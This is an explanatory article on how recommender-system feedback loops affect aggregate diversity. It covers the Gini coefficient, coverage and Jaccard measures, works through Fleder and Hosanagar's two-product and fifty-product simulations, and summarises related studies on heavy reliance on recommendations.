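# Long-term effects of recommender systems on aggregate diversity: what simulations of user consumption show

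## What is aggregate diversity, and how is it studied by simulation?

A recommender system is software that ranks items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will like or choose. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services use them to fill playlists, and social networks use them to order posts. The predictions are based on records of past behaviour, which are sometimes ratings (explicit feedback) but more often purchases, plays and clicks (implicit feedback). Users then choose partly from what the system shows them, and their choices are recorded and used for the next round of predictions. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. They disagree about how it affects aggregate diversity, which is how widely the consumption of a whole population spreads over the available items.

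Most of the systems in this research use collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what people with similar histories consumed or liked. A simple version appears in an early simulation by Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. It compares one customer's purchase counts with everyone else's, keeps the most similar customers, and recommends whatever that group bought most. Other versions replace the search for similar customers with a fitted model. Matrix factorisation, for instance, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In both cases the system needs to know nothing about the items except who consumed them. (Content-based filtering, the main alternative, works from descriptions such as genre or author.)

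The spread of consumption across items matters to several groups, whose interests can differ. Fleder and Hosanagar worried that some popular recommender designs steer customers to familiar hits when lesser-known items would have suited them better, contrary to a common view at the time that recommenders would lead people to niche products they would never have found alone. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, note that an artist's royalties may depend on whether a streaming platform recommends the artist. They also connect the variety of what people see and hear with inclusion and non-discrimination, which is why the subject interests people outside computer science. For online marketplaces, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, expect that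 low diversity in the long run would make items harder to discover and widen the gap between large and small sellers. Platforms can also benefit financially from variety. Adomavicius and Kwon (2011), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Novelty and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, gave the example of Netflix, which paid less to license obscure films than new releases.

More diversity is not always better. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that people enjoy talking with friends about films they have all watched, which may limit how much diversity consumers want. They also mention the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who feared that filters would split society into groups with nothing in common. A fall in aggregate diversity could hurt a niche musician but slightly benefit colleagues by giving them more to talk about. The simulations measure the fall but don't show whether it is bad overall.

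### Whose diversity, and diversity of what

Aggregate diversity concerns demand. A shop may stock a million products but make nearly all its sales from a few hundred. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore distinguish product variety (what the firm offers) from sales diversity (how evenly sales are spread across those products). Their simulation keeps the set of products fixed, so any change in sales diversity comes from what people buy.

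Individual diversity, which is how widely one user's consumption spreads over items, can rise while aggregate diversity falls. If every listener in a country adds the same new singer to a collection that no one else shares, each listener's individual diversity rises, but the country's listening becomes more concentrated on one artist. User similarity, the overlap between different people's histories, also rises in this case, and researchers call such a rise homogenization. But greater similarity doesn't always mean lower aggregate diversity. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that users' purchases are identical both when everyone buys the same single product, which concentrates sales as much as possible, and when everyone buys every product in equal amounts, which spreads sales evenly.

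Authors have often used these words loosely. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found the terminology so fragmented that they built a taxonomy. In their scheme, diversity can belong to an individual (the range of things a user consumes), an item (the range of users who consume it) or the whole system.

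A further distinction, which applies to all of these, is between exposure (what users are shown) and consumption (what they choose). A service could show all its items equally often and still find that everyone picks the same one, or it could show everyone the same short list while users ignore it and choose as they did before. A result about one therefore need not hold for the other. The term "aggregate diversity" can obscure this distinction, because Adomavicius and Kwon, in the volume that Castells and colleagues edited, use it for the number of distinct items that a system recommends across all users. This measures exposure, not whether anyone consumed those items.

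### The measures

The standard measure of aggregate diversity is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found it among the two most frequently used measures in its field. Let there be n items, let xᵢ be the total consumption of item i, and sort the items in ascending order, so that x₁ belongs to the least consumed item and xₙ to the most consumed. Then

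G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

The factor (2i − n − 1) is negative for items in the lower half of the ranking and positive for those in the upper half. If all items are consumed equally, the terms cancel and G is 0. If one item gets all the consumption, G is 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 for a large catalogue but only 0.8 for a catalogue of five. A higher Gini therefore means lower diversity. Doubling all consumption leaves G unchanged, so it can be used to compare a busy month with a quiet one. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to exposure, with xᵢ as the exposure item i received, so a reader has to check whether a given paper's Gini is calculated from consumption or exposure.

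The Lorenz curve, L(u), gives the share of all consumption that goes to the least-consumed fraction u of items. If all items are consumed equally, the bottom half gets half the consumption, and the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the consumption, the further the curve sags below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the whole area under the diagonal, or G = 1 − 2∫₀¹ L(u) du. Real demand is heavily concentrated even before considering what a recommender adds. Fleder and Hosanagar collected earlier Gini estimates of 0.70 for an online clothing retailer, 0.724 for sales of debut albums, and about 0.75 for online books.

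Coverage is a simpler measure. It is the number of distinct items consumed (or recommended) at least once, divided by the number of items in the catalogue. An item needs to appear only once to count, so a system can score high while recommending some items only a few times, as *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) observes. Coverage can also hide a decline in diversity over time. If researchers compute it over the whole accumulated history of a fixed catalogue, it can never fall, because an item stays in the count once somebody has consumed it.

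For user similarity the usual tool is the Jaccard index. Write Iᵤ for the set of items that user u has consumed. For two users u and v,

J(u,v) = |Iᵤ ∩ Iᵥ| / |Iᵤ ∪ Iᵥ|

that is, the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets), and averaging it over all pairs of users gives one number for the population. It depends only on whether a user consumed an item, so one play of a song counts as much as a thousand.

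### Four users and five items

A small example shows how these measures can diverge. A service has five items, A to E, and four users. In the first month, the first user consumes A twice, the second B twice, the third C twice and the fourth D twice. Nobody consumes E. The item totals in ascending order are 0, 2, 2, 2, 2. For five items the factors (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the numerator is 0 − 4 + 0 + 4 + 8 = 8. The denominator is 5 × 8 = 40, so G = 0.2.

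Then the service promotes item E on its front page. A purely collaborative filter could hardly have recommended E, since E has no consumption history. In the second month each user consumes their own item once and E once. Total consumption is still 8, but the item totals are now 1, 1, 1, 1, 4. The numerator becomes −4 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 16 = 12, and G = 0.3.

Aggregate diversity fell when measured by the Gini coefficient but rose from 4/5 to 5/5 when measured by coverage. Each user now has two items instead of one, and any two users share one of the three items they have between them, so pairwise similarity rose from 0 to 1/3.

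The Lorenz curves for the two months show why the Gini coefficient and coverage disagree. The least consumed item's share rose from zero to one eighth, which made consumption more equal at the bottom, but the most consumed item's share rose from a quarter to a half, which made it less equal at the top. The curves therefore cross. The Gini coefficient reflects both changes and shows more inequality overall because the second outweighs the first, while coverage reflects only the first. Neither measure is wrong, since coverage matters to a musician whose first song finally gets a listener, and something closer to the Gini coefficient matters to one whose share of plays has halved.

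Small decisions about the calculation can also change the result. If an analyst leaves out items with no consumption, for example, the first month has four items with equal totals and a Gini of 0, so the same change in behaviour appears as a rise from 0 to 0.3.

Item totals also don't show which users consumed which items. The second month's totals of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 could also have arisen if two users consumed only E, twice each, while the third consumed A and B and the fourth consumed C and D. The last column of the table shows this variant.

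| Measure | First month | Second month | Same totals, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item totals | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coverage | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Average items per user | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average Jaccard index | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Gini and coverage are identical in the last two columns, yet in one case everyone consumes a mix of items and in the other, two people consume only E. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the same criticism of item-side measures, because two algorithms can score the same on them and still treat users differently.

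Whether a user's consumption appears to broaden can depend on how individual diversity is measured. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) computes a Gini coefficient for each user over only the items that user has consumed. In the example, this coefficient is 0 in both months, because consumption is perfectly even whether the user consumes one item twice or two items once each. The number of distinct items, however, doubles. A Gini coefficient computed over all five items would also show the broadening, falling from 0.8 to 0.6. So when two studies disagree about whether recommendations widen individual taste, it is worth checking first whether they measured how many distinct items each person consumes or how evenly that person's consumption is spread across them.

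### The parts and the cycle of a simulation

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate agents follow stated rules. The modeller writes rules for individual users and for the recommender, runs the model, and observes what the population does. Any fall in diversity emerges from the agents' combined actions and is not programmed in directly.

*Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021) describes a general framework made up of users, items and a recommender. Users have preferences, an active period, a rate of consumption, a likelihood of giving feedback, and a consumption strategy, which is the rule by which they pick items (following personal recommendations, following popularity, or mixing the two). Items have content descriptions and dates when they enter and leave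 the catalogue. The recommender has an algorithm for predicting and ranking, and a current database of feedback. Unlike a real platform, the modeller knows each user's true preferences, having specified them, and can therefore check whether a recommendation was actually good for the user who accepted it.

After the modeller has set up the users, the catalogue and some initial data, the model repeats a cycle:

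1. Recommend. The system scores the items for each active user and shows the few with the highest scores.
2. Choose. Each active user picks something, from the recommendations or elsewhere.
3. Record. The choice, or the user's rating of it, goes into the database.
4. Retrain. The system recomputes its predictions from the enlarged database.
5. Measure. The program logs quantities such as the Gini coefficient, and the next round begins.

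The second step requires modelers to invent the most. Many models give each user an awareness set, which contains the items the user knows about and can therefore choose. A choice model then gives the probability that the user chooses each of these items. A common formula makes the probability of choosing item i proportional to exp(Vᵢ/τ), where Vᵢ is the item's value to the user and τ sets how random the choice is. As τ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the highest-value item approaches 1, and as τ grows, all items become closer to equally likely.

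Barlacchi and colleagues (2026), for example, train a recommender on the early months of real Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music service Last.fm, then simulate what users consume afterwards. On each simulated day, a user consumes as many items as the same person did on that date in the real data. For each item, the user picks from a list of 20 recommendations with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently from a personal set of known items. They retrain the recommender at the end of each simulated month, for two years. Users never follow recommendations when η is 0 and always do when it is 1.

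A single Gini figure from such a run means little without something to compare it with. Fleder and Hosanagar make the most direct comparison. They compute G₀ for a period without recommendations and G₁ for an equivalent period with them, and say that the recommender has a concentration bias if G₁ is greater than G₀. Because the choices are partly random, they averaged their main results over 1,000 simulated markets. Studies with an adoption rate can compare final outcomes at different values of η to see whether populations that rely more on recommendations end up less diverse. They can instead hold η fixed and follow the Gini from month to month to see whether a population's diversity declines as the loop repeats. Diversity could fall every month even if recommendations had raised it to a high level at the start.

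### Why researchers simulate

Academic researchers usually test recommenders offline. They take a fixed dataset of past behaviour, hide part of it, and check how well the algorithm predicts the hidden part. This is a cheap and useful way to compare algorithms, and it can also show how varied their recommendations are. But the recommendations can't change the choices already recorded in the dataset, so these tests can't show effects that build up over many rounds of recommending and choosing. Adomavicius and colleagues add that laboratory studies with real participants have a similar limit, since most involve a short and often single session.

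Experiments on live platforms capture real responses, but *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the costs of using them to study long-term effects as prohibitive. Outsiders also seldom get the chance to run them. Platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their own recommenders, but Pappalardo and colleagues report that external researchers have restricted access to the results and that companies are reluctant to share the data needed to repeat a study.

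Pappalardo and colleagues also point out a problem that would remain even with full access. A controlled experiment compares users who receive a recommendation with users who do not, and it assumes that the recommendations do not affect the second group. On a social platform they usually do, because the treated users' choices influence the untreated users, so the measured difference between the groups may misstate the effect of the recommender. A simulation avoids this by running the whole population twice, once with the recommender and once without.

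A simulation can also repeat a run from the same starting conditions, change one rule at a time, and cover years of consumption in an afternoon. In *Consumption and Performance*, Zhang, Adomavicius and Gupta (2020) varied how simulated users consume under conditions that live systems would not allow, and linked heavy reliance on recommendations to a decline in the recommender's performance. But a simulation's results depend on its rules. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that simulations rest on heavy assumptions, including how simulated users choose, and are poor at revealing outcomes that nobody anticipated. They suggest using simulations as prototypes to find out which effects are worth testing in a proper experiment.

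## Why can following recommendations concentrate what people consume?

Fleder and Hosanagar used a two-product model to show how a recommender that learns from sales can concentrate them. In the model, a shop sells a white product and a black product to customers who arrive one at a time and each buy one. Without a recommendation, a customer buys white with probability p and black with probability 1 − p. Before each purchase, the shop recommends the product that has sold more so far, or picks one at random if sales are equal. The customer accepts the recommendation with probability η, whichever product it is. Fleder and Hosanagar write this probability as r, and it plays the same role as the adoption rate η in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues.

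The customers represent a group of people with similar tastes. Real collaborative filters have to find such groups, but in the model the group is already known, so the shop only has to count what the group has bought. Everyone has the same p, and p never changes, so any concentration comes from the recommendations and not from a change in what people like.

### The two possible long-run shares

When white is ahead, the shop recommends white, and the next customer can end up buying it in two ways. With probability 1 − η the customer ignores the recommendation and then buys white with probability p. With probability η the customer accepts and buys white for certain. White's chance of the next sale is therefore

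h = p(1 − η) + η

When black is ahead, white sells only to a customer who ignores the recommendation and prefers white:

l = p(1 − η)

When sales are level, white's chance is the average of these, m = p(1 − η) + η/2.

Fleder and Hosanagar prove that for any η strictly between 0 and 1, one product eventually takes a lead that it never loses. From then on, the recommendation stays the same. If white has the permanent lead, every later sale goes to white with probability h, so its share of all sales approaches h, just as the share of heads approaches one half over repeated tosses of a fair coin. If black has the permanent lead, white's share approaches l. Unless every customer prefers the same product, white's share never settles at p, the share it would approach without recommendations.

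Whether both endings are possible depends on p and η. White can hold a lead only if it wins more than half of the sales while the shop recommends it, so h must exceed ½. Black can hold a lead only if white wins fewer than half of the sales while the shop recommends black, so l must be below ½. Rearranging gives

white can win if p > (½ − η)/(1 − η)

black can win if p < ½/(1 − η)

With η = 0.25, black can win only if p is below 0.67. At p = 0.90, white therefore always wins, and its share rises from 0.90 to 0.925. Once η reaches ½, both conditions hold for every p between 0 and 1. A recommender that decides at least half of all purchases can therefore make either product the permanent winner, even one that hardly anyone would have chosen without a recommendation.

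### Why early luck can decide the winner

If p = 0.70 and η = 0.50, then l = 0.35, h = 0.85 and m = 0.60. White would get 70% of sales without recommendations, but it ends up with either 85% or 35% when they are used.

We can find the probability of each from white's lead in sales, which rises or falls by one with every purchase. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that a one-sale lead ever disappears is (1 − h)/h = 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, for white and l/(1 − l) = 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, for black. Starting from level sales, white takes the lead with probability 0.60 and then keeps it for good with probability 0.82, so the probability of both is 0.49. For black, the corresponding probabilities are 0.40 and 0.46, which give 0.18. Otherwise, sales become level again and the process restarts. White's chance of eventually winning is therefore 0.49/(0.49 + 0.18), or about 0.73,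 and black's is about 0.27.

For two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance of white's share from one half. Without recommendations it is 0.20. With them it is 0.35 if white wins and 0.15 if black wins, and the probability-weighted average is about 0.30. Concentration therefore rises by half on average. In the roughly one quarter of markets where black wins, sales end up slightly more even than before, but the less preferred product outsells the other by nearly two to one.

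Black's chance of winning falls to about 5% if the first customer buys white and rises to about 61% if the first customer buys black. Customers' tastes are the same in both cases, but the first sale determines what the shop recommends to the second customer, whose purchase then affects the third. Luck matters less once a market has some history. If white already leads by three sales when the shop starts recommending, black wins only about once in 700 markets. The model therefore suggests that chance mostly decides whether new products succeed, while established favourites become more popular.

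The table applies the same formulas to other values.

| p | η | White's possible long-run shares | Gini without recommendations | Average Gini with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.925 (always) | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.70 (81%) or 0.45 (19%) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 (73%) or 0.35 (27%) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.89 (52%) or 0.14 (48%) | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 (84%) or 0.38 (16%) | 0.45 | 0.42 |

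Recommendations change the market most when customers only slightly prefer one product (p = 0.55) and usually follow the shop's recommendations. Without recommendations, the market would have been split almost evenly, but instead one product ends up with almost all of it, and nobody could have predicted which. Fleder and Hosanagar conclude that recommenders can create hits.

### When concentration can fall

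The last row of the table shows how concentration can fall. If white is the favourite, a win for black makes the market more even whenever black's final share, 1 − l, is smaller than p. This happens when p > 1/(2 − η). Usually white still wins often enough, and gains enough when it does, to raise the average Gini. The average can fall only when customers strongly prefer one product and the recommender is still powerful enough for the other to win.

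Fleder and Hosanagar attribute these exceptions largely to how the model starts. The shop's records begin with one sale of each product, so its first recommendation is equally likely to be black or white, even if 95% of customers would choose white. If the first customer in the last row's case instead chooses without a recommendation, and the shop's records begin with that sale, black wins only about 3% of the time. The average Gini then rises from 0.45 to 0.47, reversing the original result.

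The model simplifies by assuming that customers accept a poor recommendation as readily as a good one, and that both products start with a sales record, so the shop can recommend either. It also covers only one group of similar people. If a second group preferred black as strongly as the first prefers white, then without recommendations the two groups together would buy equal amounts of each. A recommender that strengthened each group's own favourite would concentrate each group's purchases, but the total would remain evenly split, so aggregate diversity would not change. Fleder and Hosanagar used simulation to find out what happens when many overlapping groups share one catalogue.

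### A market with fifty products

Fleder and Hosanagar simulate a market of 50 consumers and 50 products, each a point on a two-dimensional map of tastes. The closer a product is to a consumer, the better it suits them. The points are drawn from a normal distribution, so most lie near the centre, which represents mainstream taste, and a few lie far out.

Consumers can only buy what is in their awareness set. At the start, the probability that a consumer knows a product is

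0.75 exp(−c²/0.35) + 0.25 exp(−d²/0.117)

where c is the product's distance from the centre of the map and d is its distance from the consumer. The c term stands for mass advertising, which makes mainstream products widely known, and the d term for niche products that people come across because they match their own tastes. Before any recommendations, the average consumer knows about 6 of the 50 products.

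Each round, a consumer either buys one known product or buys nothing. The choice model is the exponential formula from the previous section, with a product's value set to −10 log d. The chance of choosing a product is therefore proportional to d⁻¹⁰, so doubling the distance d makes a product about a thousand times less likely to sell. Buying nothing counts as a product at distance 0.75, which is closer than nearly 90% of the real ones. Fleder and Hosanagar chose the multiplier of 10 to give a Gini of 0.72 without recommendations, the average of their estimates for real markets, so this figure is an input to the simulation.

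Just before a consumer chooses, the system recommends one product. The consumer permanently learns that the product exists (the awareness effect), and the product's value rises by an amount δ for that one purchase (the salience effect), because a recommended item is easier to notice and click, and its presentation may be persuasive. In the main runs δ is 5, which affects choice as much as moving the product about 40% closer to the consumer. This boost is fairly small. The thirteenth-closest product, which has almost no chance of selling unaided, still sells less than 1% of the time when recommended, compared with 48% at δ = 15. The main results therefore come mostly from recommendations changing which product consumers choose among those that already suit them.

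Fleder and Hosanagar compare two collaborative filters. The standard one finds the consumers most similar to a given consumer and recommends the product they have bought most. The other discounts popular products by dividing each product's sales within that group by its sales in the whole market, then recommends the product with the highest ratio. If the group accounts for 10 of a hit's 100 sales and 4 of an obscure song's 5 sales, the standard filter recommends the hit and the discounted filter recommends the obscure song. People in the industry told Fleder and Hosanagar that such discounting was common, reasoning that customers already know about hits.

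### What happened to diversity

In each of 1,000 randomly drawn markets, consumers bought first without recommendations and then with them (for 50 rounds each, according to Fleder and Hosanagar's 2008 working paper). The mean Gini rose from 0.72 to 0.81 with the standard filter and to 0.74 with the discounted one. Fleder and Hosanagar expected the discounted filter to do better, but were surprised that it still lowered diversity on average. It lowered diversity in 83% of the markets in the version published in 2009 and 84% in the working paper. The main averages are the same in both.

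They also tried some deliberately simple recommenders, which help to put these numbers in context.

| What the system recommends | Mean Gini | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | |
| Standard collaborative filter | 0.81 | +0.09 |
| Discounted collaborative filter | 0.74 | +0.02 |
| The single best seller | 0.81 | +0.09 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 | +0.14 |
| The median seller | 0.61 | −0.11 |
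| The lowest seller | 0.45 | −0.27 |

Recommending the lowest-selling item reduced the Gini coefficient by far more than any other system raised it. Whether following recommendations concentrates consumption therefore depends on which items the system recommends.

The standard personalised filter concentrated sales as much as recommending the same best seller to everybody. Fleder and Hosanagar explain that many consumers ignored the best seller when it was far from their tastes. The filter recommended products that were popular among similar people, and consumers followed these recommendations more often. Personalisation made each recommendation less biased towards the overall favourite but more effective, and in this market these two effects roughly cancelled out.

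### Three mechanisms

The two-product model isolates popularity reinforcement, where sales lead to recommendations and recommendations lead to more sales. Fleder and Hosanagar saw the same process in the larger market when they plotted each product's share before and after the standard filter was introduced. Small shares tended to shrink and large shares tended to grow, while a few products with middling sales became hits.

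A collaborative filter also cannot recommend a product nobody has bought, however well it would suit someone. The two-product model leaves this problem out by giving both products an initial sale, but in the simulation an obscure product at the edge of the map can remain unsold indefinitely. Discounting doesn't help, because a product with no sales has no score to adjust. Fleder and Hosanagar think this is part of why the discounted filter still raised the Gini. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by giving every product a few sales at the start and running the discounted filter again.

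Content-based filtering does not use past sales to choose what to recommend, so it offers an indirect check on both mechanisms. Fleder and Hosanagar did not simulate it, but they expected that it would not produce the same dynamics. Wu and colleagues later ran a simulation using film ratings, which Pappalardo and colleagues summarise. They found that collaborative filtering increased sales concentration while a content-based recommender reduced it. This fits the idea that learning from other people's consumption causes concentration, although the two kinds of system also differ in other ways.

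Collaborative filters also steer similar users to the same item. If ten people have similar histories, the filter bases their recommendations on much the same neighbours and is likely to recommend the same item to all ten, even though it may be new to each of them. In the simulation, the discounted filter raised the average number of different products each person bought from 1.67 to 1.83, and the number each person knew of from about 6.0 to 6.8. Yet the Gini went up, because people were discovering products that others were already buying. With the standard filter, people also learned of more products but bought a narrower range, 1.47 on average. Researchers later argued at length over whether individual and aggregate diversity really move in opposite directions.

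The contribution of each mechanism is hard to isolate. Discounting removed 0.07 of the 0.09 rise, which suggests that the standard filter's preference for popular items causes most of the rise. But discounting also changes which items similar users see, so the 0.07 does not measure popularity reinforcement alone. The small remaining rise also does not appear in every simulation. Pappalardo and colleagues describe one by Hazrati and Ricci, based on Amazon data, in which a collaborative filter that penalised popular items made sales of Kindle books and games more diverse than with no recommendations.

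### Informing people and influencing them

To separate the effect of telling people about products from the effect of pushing them towards particular ones, Fleder and Hosanagar set δ to 0, so that a recommendation could add a product to a consumer's awareness set but did nothing else. The standard filter then raised the Gini by only 1.4%, compared with about 12% in the main runs, and the discounted filter lowered it by 1.4%. With both filters, concentration increased as δ grew.

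The feedback loop is weak in this case because a recommendation makes a difference only if the consumer did not already know the product, and people already know most popular products. Similarly, in a simulation by Wu and colleagues, recommending popular items to people who had already heard of them had little effect, while recommending niche items could have a large effect.

The size of δ also affects who benefits. When recommendations only informed consumers, the simulated firm sold more and consumers bought products closer to their tastes. Both gains were larger with the discounted filter. As δ increased, the firm continued to sell more, but consumers began to choose the recommended product over ones that suited them better. Fleder and Hosanagar do not conclude that this necessarily leaves consumers worse off. If taking the recommended song saves someone ten minutes of browsing, part of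 δ reflects a real benefit, which may make up for a slightly worse match. Consumers are worse off if they choose the song merely because the recommendation caught their eye.

Fleder and Hosanagar doubted that recommendations often work only by informing people, and pointed to experiments by Senecal and Nantel in which recommendations swayed people who already knew about all the products. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. For six months the site recommended films from the first group only. The researchers also asked users what they expected of films in the first and second groups, so the second group's films got attention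 without being recommended. They left the third group alone as a control.

Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Drawing attention to a film raised this figure by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the figure by 1.8 points. Awareness alone therefore accounts for a small part of the recommendations' effect, and a simulation with δ set to 0 would leave out most of it.

However, the extra effect on MovieLens seems to come less from salience than from information about quality, which is how Aridor and colleagues explain it. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's prediction and led more of them to open the film's details page. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, by contrast, δ gives every recommended product the same boost, whether or not it suits the consumer, so δ seems to describe the strength of real recommendations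 better than how they work. If real recommendations influence people mainly by telling them which items they will like, accurate ones should send people with different tastes to different items, and concentration might rise less than the simulation implies. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure concentration.

### How sturdy the result is

The main simulation lets people buy the same product repeatedly, which makes sense for songs but less so for films. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore added a taste for variety, which lowers the value of a product that the consumer has bought recently. With a moderate taste for variety, both filters still raised the Gini, by 0.08 and 0.01. With the strongest taste for variety they tried, the standard filter raised it by 0.04 and the discounted filter lowered it by 0.04. When they banned repeat purchases, the standard filter still concentrated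 sales because it kept recommending products that others had bought.

They interpret these results to mean that it matters when people use recommendations. Someone who turns to a recommender only when tired of the usual things will ignore the familiar hits and accept less popular suggestions, so a discounted filter can increase diversity. A personalised radio station or news site influences people all the time, and then diversity falls even with discounting. A preference for whatever one bought last time also weakens the effect, because consumers with this habit follow few recommendations of any kind.

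Fleder and Hosanagar also varied the market itself. They tried maps with evenly spread points, maps with a dense cluster and a few distant outliers, and consumers who at first knew only mainstream products. They combined these with different numbers of consumers and products, down to 25 of each. Across all the settings they tabulate, the standard filter raised the mean Gini by 0.03 to 0.09, while the discounted filter's effect ranged from practically nothing to 0.07. The effects were weakest on the maps with outliers, because people with very unusual tastes rejected what the system offered.

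In one setting, recommendations still concentrated sales even though every consumer knew every product from the start. Concentration therefore does not require consumers to be unaware of niche products, and a shop could not avoid it just by making its catalogue easier to search.

The direction of the effect thus holds up well within this kind of model, but the simulated markets are much simpler than real platforms. None of the tabulated markets has more than 50 products, and the average consumer buys fewer than two different ones, whereas a music streaming subscriber can choose from millions of songs. In the model, tastes don't change and no new products arrive. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* reports that later simulations by other researchers, using different techniques, led to similar insights. That gives some reason to trust the mechanism beyond this small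 market, but not to expect a rise of 0.09 on any real platform.

### Compared with what?

All the changes reported so far are relative to a market with no recommendations, but many shops had bestseller lists before they had personalised recommenders. In the simulation, a list of the top five sellers gives a mean Gini of 0.85. Replacing the list with the standard filter lowers it to 0.81, and replacing it with the discounted filter lowers it to 0.74. The standard filter therefore reduces diversity in a shop that previously recommended nothing but increases it in one that promoted its bestsellers. Fleder and Hosanagar suggest that this is one reason people disagree about what recommenders do.

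Some experiments on real platforms fit this pattern. Pappalardo and colleagues describe two experiments, one at the furniture retailer Wayfair and one with about 900,000 Spotify users, in which the control groups saw popular furniture or podcasts. In both, personalised recommendations made aggregate consumption more diverse. In a field test by Lee and Hosanagar, where the control group saw no recommendations, collaborative filtering made aggregate sales less diverse. The platforms and products differ, so the choice of control group may not fully explain the different results. Other experiments with no-recommendation control groups have given mixed results.

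Even without recommendations or bestseller lists, people may not choose independently, because they talk to each other. In *Word of Mouth and Taste Matching*, Hervas-Drane (2009) modelled consumers who can try products themselves or ask other consumers for suggestions, and found that word of mouth increased the concentration of sales. A recommender that replaces conversations with friends might therefore increase concentration less than one that replaces solitary browsing, or even reduce it. Consumers in Fleder and Hosanagar's model never talk to each other, so its baseline of 0.72 includes social influence only to the extent that such influence affected the real markets used to set the baseline.

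Some later simulations build popularity into the baseline. In the model by Barlacchi and colleagues, users who ignore the recommender choose from a list made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often bought before, and 20% random items. Popular items therefore have an advantage even when η is 0. Any rise in concentration in such a model is in addition to what popularity already produces, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Fleder and Hosanagar's.

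A changing catalogue can also confuse comparisons of diversity before and after a shop introduces a recommender, because real shops often expanded their range at the same time. The wider range may spread sales out while recommendations concentrate them. If the wider range has the larger effect, diversity will increase after the recommender arrives, but by less than it would have without the recommender.

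## Does heavier reliance on recommendations make the recommender worse over time?

Fleder and Hosanagar compared markets with and without a recommender. Zhang and colleagues instead kept a recommender running and varied how simulated users chose what to consume, to see how well the system would serve them after many rounds of feedback. Their main result, which they call the longitudinal performance paradox, is that relying on recommendations helps users discover items they like but later makes both recommendations and consumption less diverse. This reliance also makes the system's predictions improve more slowly.

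The safest reading of this research is that heavy reliance on recommendations leaves a recommender less accurate than it would otherwise have become, though not necessarily less accurate than it was. For example, a system's average error might fall from 1 star to 0.9 over a year when it could have fallen to 0.7. This reading follows the 2020 paper, which is more exact than some other descriptions of the research. Two of those descriptions report a decline. The research began with a 2013 conference paper by Adomavicius, Gupta and colleagues, *Understanding longitudinal dynamics of recommender systems performance*. According to Jannach and Leitner, in *Agent-based Modeling in E-commerce*, that paper found that recommendations can become increasingly inaccurate and homogeneous when customers rely on them heavily. The 2021 overview by Adomavicius and colleagues also describes the system's quality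 as diminishing over time.

### How the simulation works

Zhang and colleagues use the framework of users, items and recommender that Adomavicius and colleagues describe in their overview. In each round, some of the active users choose an item according to their consumption strategy and consume it. They then rate it according to their true preferences and submit the rating with a certain probability. The recommender retrains on the submitted ratings. Users and items have limited lifespans.

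Fleder and Hosanagar's recommender counts purchases, whereas this one learns from ratings. If many people buy a song and dislike it, a system that counts purchases will recommend it more, but one that uses ratings can recommend it less. A rating-based system can therefore correct some of its mistakes, provided that people try the items and rate them.

Zhang and colleagues follow three outcomes:

- Prediction accuracy is how close the system's predicted ratings come to users' actual preferences.
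- Consumption relevance is how well the items that users consume match their preferences.
- Consumption diversity is how varied the consumed items are. Porcaro and colleagues interpret the result for this outcome as a fall in aggregate diversity.

Relevance and diversity can move in different directions. If everyone plays the same song and the system correctly predicts that they will love it, relevance is high and diversity is as low as possible.

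The effect of relying on recommendations would be hard to measure on a real platform because users choose their own strategies. Someone who accepts every recommendation may have had narrow tastes to begin with, or may know little about the catalogue. Adomavicius and colleagues cite this self-selection as an example of a confounding factor that field experiments may be unable to control. A simulation avoids the problem because the modeller assigns the strategies.

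### Why a prediction that is too low can last

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why reliance on recommendations harms the system's learning. It points out that ratings are never a random sample of opinions. Even without a recommender, people try to choose things they will like, so the ratings lean towards favourable ones. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Recommenders make the problem worse because they mostly lead people to items with high predicted ratings, so the system learns little about everything else.

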